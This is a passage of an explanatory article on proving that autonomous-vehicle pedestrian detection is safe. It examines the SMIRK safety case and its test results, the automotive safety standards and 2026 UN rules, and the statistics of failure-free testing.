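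This calculation also holds only if the software stays the same. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared with one release, so miles driven before that release could not have revealed it. Companies therefore have to test encounters with the rarest objects on a track or in simulation, and repeat the tests whenever the software changes.

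## A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Nobody can test a car against every object it might meet, so its developers have to argue from limited evidence that its mistakes will rarely hurt anyone. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

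*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the part of an emergency-braking system that recognises pedestrians. The system, SMIRK, runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its code, pictures and test results are public, so outsiders can check the argument. The developers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of evidence. One company led the detector's training, and engineers from another tested it on pictures not used in training.

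### What SMIRK promises

SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can fail by missing a pedestrian or by "ghost braking", braking hard for something else, such as a traffic cone. The developers considered a missed pedestrian the more severe failure, but they also reasoned that the driver could still brake in that case, whereas a driver has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking. This reasoning assumes an attentive driver, so it would not hold for a robotaxi.

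The promise applies only under these operating conditions:

- a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, with clear markings
- clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead and clean sensors
- a speed of at most 70 km/h and no other traffic
- no objects except one pedestrian at most, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h

The pedestrian must also be upright. A person sitting or lying on the road is outside the claim.

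### Eight simulated people

The developers wrote requirements for the pictures as well as the detector. For example, the pictures had to show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle, and sometimes partly out of view. The box drawn around each person could be at most 10% larger than necessary in any direction.

The simulator had eight suitable human figures. Each appeared in the same 616 scenarios, crossing the road or moving along it at different speeds. The developers trained the detector on two men and a woman and kept a different woman, a child and a male construction worker for the final test. This is stricter than the usual held-out test, which shuffles the pictures before splitting them and would have put the same figures in both sets.

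The eight figures roughly match the victims of fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden by age and sex, with a few more women to reduce possible bias. But that balance applies to the whole collection, and the training pictures contained no children.

The simulator also makes a shortcut possible. Nothing appears in its scenes unless a script puts it there, so a detector could do well by treating anything that stands out against the fields as a pedestrian. The developers had to add pictures of cylinders to the training data before the detector could tell pedestrians from simple shapes, and even then it labelled some cones, spheres and pyramids as pedestrians.

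### A second program that can say no

SMIRK decides whether to brake in these steps:

1. The radar tracks an object and calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds (78 metres at 70 km/h), SMIRK sends the latest camera picture to the detector.
3. The detector, a small network called YOLOv5s, looks for a pedestrian.
4. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the picture resembles the training pictures.
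5. A few fixed rules catch absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
6. If every check agrees, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a much shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to do this on the training pictures, so it should rebuild similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. The error is the average squared difference between the original pixel values x and the rebuilt values x′:

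error = (1 / N) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

SMIRK rejects a detection if the error is above 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.06 per pixel.

At close range, the errors for cylinders and pedestrians overlapped, so SMIRK skips this check within 10 metres. Beyond that distance, once it rejects an object, it keeps treating that object as an anomaly, whatever later pictures show.

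### Who gets missed

The final test used 208,884 pictures. The table compares the detector alone with the combination of detector and anomaly detector:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 pictures within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
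| Half-second stretches with two or more misses in five pictures | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the anomaly detector. Borg and colleagues conclude that the two together meet every requirement. But the last requirement, as originally written, allows such lapses in only 1% of stretches, not 3%, and the combination fails that limit.

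The anomaly detector removed 307 false detections within 80 metres, including all the simple shapes. It also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, and the published totals imply that every one of these people was within 50 metres of the car. The results by subgroup show who they were:

| Subgroup | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly detector | Share found with anomaly detector |
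|---|---|---|---|
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 96.2% |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 99.9% |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 93.6% |
| Anyone running | 1,882 − 1,166 = 716 | 1,882 | 96.7% |
| Anyone at the edge of the picture | 165 | 226 | 78.1% |

Borg and colleagues treat children as the most difficult case and show that SMIRK still meets the limits for them. Most of the children it missed were more than 80 metres away, where a child covers only a few pixels. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the child in 0.81% of pictures.

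The construction worker is the more worrying case. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 rejected detections. Since every figure went through the same scenarios, SMIRK must have missed him in about 8% of the pictures within 50 metres. That is above the 7% limit, which SMIRK meets only because the limit applies to all pedestrians together. The paper doesn't explain the rejections, but his clothes may be the cause, since nobody in the training pictures was dressed for road work.

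It is also unclear how often SMIRK would have failed to brake for him. SMIRK never reconsiders a rejected object, so one rejected picture could be enough to keep it from braking. The 2,546 pictures could come from anywhere from about two dozen to all 616 of his scenarios.

These results don't show that SMIRK recognises women better than men, because each of the first three rows describes a single simulated person.

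The developers also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, four of them with the construction worker. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, so SMIRK recognised the pedestrian correctly but too late to avoid the collision. In 13 scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK correctly didn't brake. The developers then repeated all the scenarios with small random changes, and the results were also satisfactory.

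### What the argument leaves out

Borg and colleagues did not systematically analyse how the argument would apply to a real vehicle. They gave all the pedestrians the same radar signature and all the shapes a simple spherical signature, and they note that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The argument excludes deliberate attacks and does not cover how SMIRK would work alongside a car's other assistance systems.

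That last gap matters because SMIRK ignores solid objects that aren't pedestrians. Its developers assume that the car has other systems for avoiding large animals and other obstacles. When the anomaly detector rejects something, SMIRK leaves the decision to the driver. Both choices are reasonable for an assistance system, but a driverless car would need a way to handle both cases.

### What the standards ask for

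ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when a system works as built but perceives its surroundings too poorly or copes badly with unusual conditions, as when SMIRK rejects a construction worker.

According to Borg and colleagues, developers following ISO 21448 test the dangerous scenarios they know about and search for unknown ones. An object missing from the training data counts as unknown until somebody finds it. Developers must then estimate how likely the remaining unknown scenarios are to cause harm, and change the system if the risk is too high. This estimate is difficult because they can't count scenarios they haven't thought of.

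ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. Its introduction says that uses of AI vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements, so it calls for an argument specific to each project. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of how ISO/PAS 8800 treats unknown objects. If a car fails to recognise an animal because its training data had no such animal, developers should trace the error to an incomplete specification of the data. This helps once someone has noticed the gap, but it doesn't show which animals are missing.

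UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for developers to consider how the types of object on the road may change during a vehicle's life, according to the scope published by GlobalSpec. But Underwriters Laboratories states that the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. Companies also don't have to make their safety cases public, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. In June 2026, the latest edition that ANSI listed was the third, from 2023.

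The United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, record safety data and monitor their vehicles on the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

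UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but one of them, Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December. The official notice gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the draft regulation describes the behaviour of animals as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. When one expert proposed counting animals as road users, others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Listing what a car must respond to helps with animals such as kangaroos, but not with objects missing from the list.

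Regulators have begun work on a second phase. Japan wants it to cover cars in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, according to a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Such a car may have no separate pedestrian detector for its developers to test the way SMIRK's developers tested theirs.

### Keeping a wrong label from causing a crash

The simplest protection is to brake for any solid obstacle in the car's path, whatever its label. The car needs only the distance to the object and the speed at which the gap is closing, from which SMIRK's radar calculates the time to collision. In Tempe, the sensors had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds while her label kept changing. The nuScenes results also suggest that lidar locates most rare objects even when they can't be identified from camera images. However, the rule can cause ghost braking, which has already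 injured test drivers, and it doesn't help with smoke or floodwater, which are dangerous but not solid.

A second sensor can detect what the first misses, which is why combining lidar and cameras improved detection of rare objects. How much it helps depends on how the car combines the two. Suppose a radar and a camera each miss 1% of pedestrians, independently. A car that brakes when either one reports a pedestrian misses 0.01%, while a car that brakes only when both do misses about 2% but has fewer false alarms. SMIRK is the second type, because each of its checks can only prevent braking.

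Sensors also don't fail independently. If something like thick smoke or a parked van makes both sensors miss the pedestrian in 0.1% of encounters, the first car misses about 0.11% of pedestrians. That is eleven times as many as it would miss if the failures were independent, even though each sensor still misses only 1%.

Flagging unfamiliar objects worked well on SMIRK's simple shapes and badly on its construction worker. Much of the harm comes from SMIRK not braking for objects it flags, a choice meant to prevent ghost braking. A driverless car could slow down for flagged objects instead. Flagging the construction worker would then delay the car rather than endanger him, but the car would also slow down for many harmless things.

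Developers can also limit where and when a car drives, as Waymo did after its cars encountered floods. Rules on driver assistance published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, distinguish it from automated driving, which by definition must handle every situation reasonably expected within its operating conditions, so narrower conditions leave fewer situations to handle. But a company can choose roads and weather far more easily than it can choose what appears on the road. Developers can easily guarantee SMIRK's condition of at most one pedestrian and no other objects in a simulator, but they can't guarantee it on a public road.

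The car must also detect when conditions are outside those it was designed for. In an early version, SMIRK's developers gave the anomaly detector the whole picture instead of the part with the pedestrian. This approach showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but single objects changed the error too little to be detected. A car may therefore need one check for its surroundings and another for individual objects.

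### How much a clean record proves

The 3/n rule used for the robotaxis shows how much testing such an argument needs. After n independent encounters without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes some 47,000 encounters.

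SMIRK braked in all 25 of its pedestrian scenarios. The developers chose these scenarios to cover many combinations of speed, angle and distance, so they aren't a random sample of the encounters a car would have. Even if they were a random sample of independent encounters, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%, or as high as 53% for the four scenarios with the construction worker.

The picture test looks much larger, but its pictures are far from independent. The simulated camera took ten per second, so neighbouring pictures are almost identical. Suppose the detector had made no mistakes at all on the final test. The bound would then depend on what counts as one encounter:

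| One encounter is | Number | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| a picture with a pedestrian | 202,712 | 0.0015% |
| a scenario | 1,848 | 0.16% |
| a simulated person | 3 | 63% |

The right row depends on why the detector fails. If the cause is a momentary pose, the first or second row may be reasonable. If the cause is somebody's clothes, more pictures of the same three people add almost nothing. The same applies to a fleet that passes the same few junctions every day.

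Changes on the road also weaken the rule. Suppose a car has met 30,000 pedestrians without a failure, and 1% of them used wheelchairs. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.01% for pedestrians overall but 1% for the 300 wheelchair users. If the company then expands into a district where 10% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, failures on them alone could push the overall rate to 0.1%, ten times the old bound, with no change to the car or its software.

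Because failures are so rare, developers can learn faster from near misses. A European Commission study listed by GlobalAutoRegs tested possible warning signs of a crash on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But a car can only measure its distance to things it has detected, so its own records may not show a near miss with a pedestrian it failed to detect.
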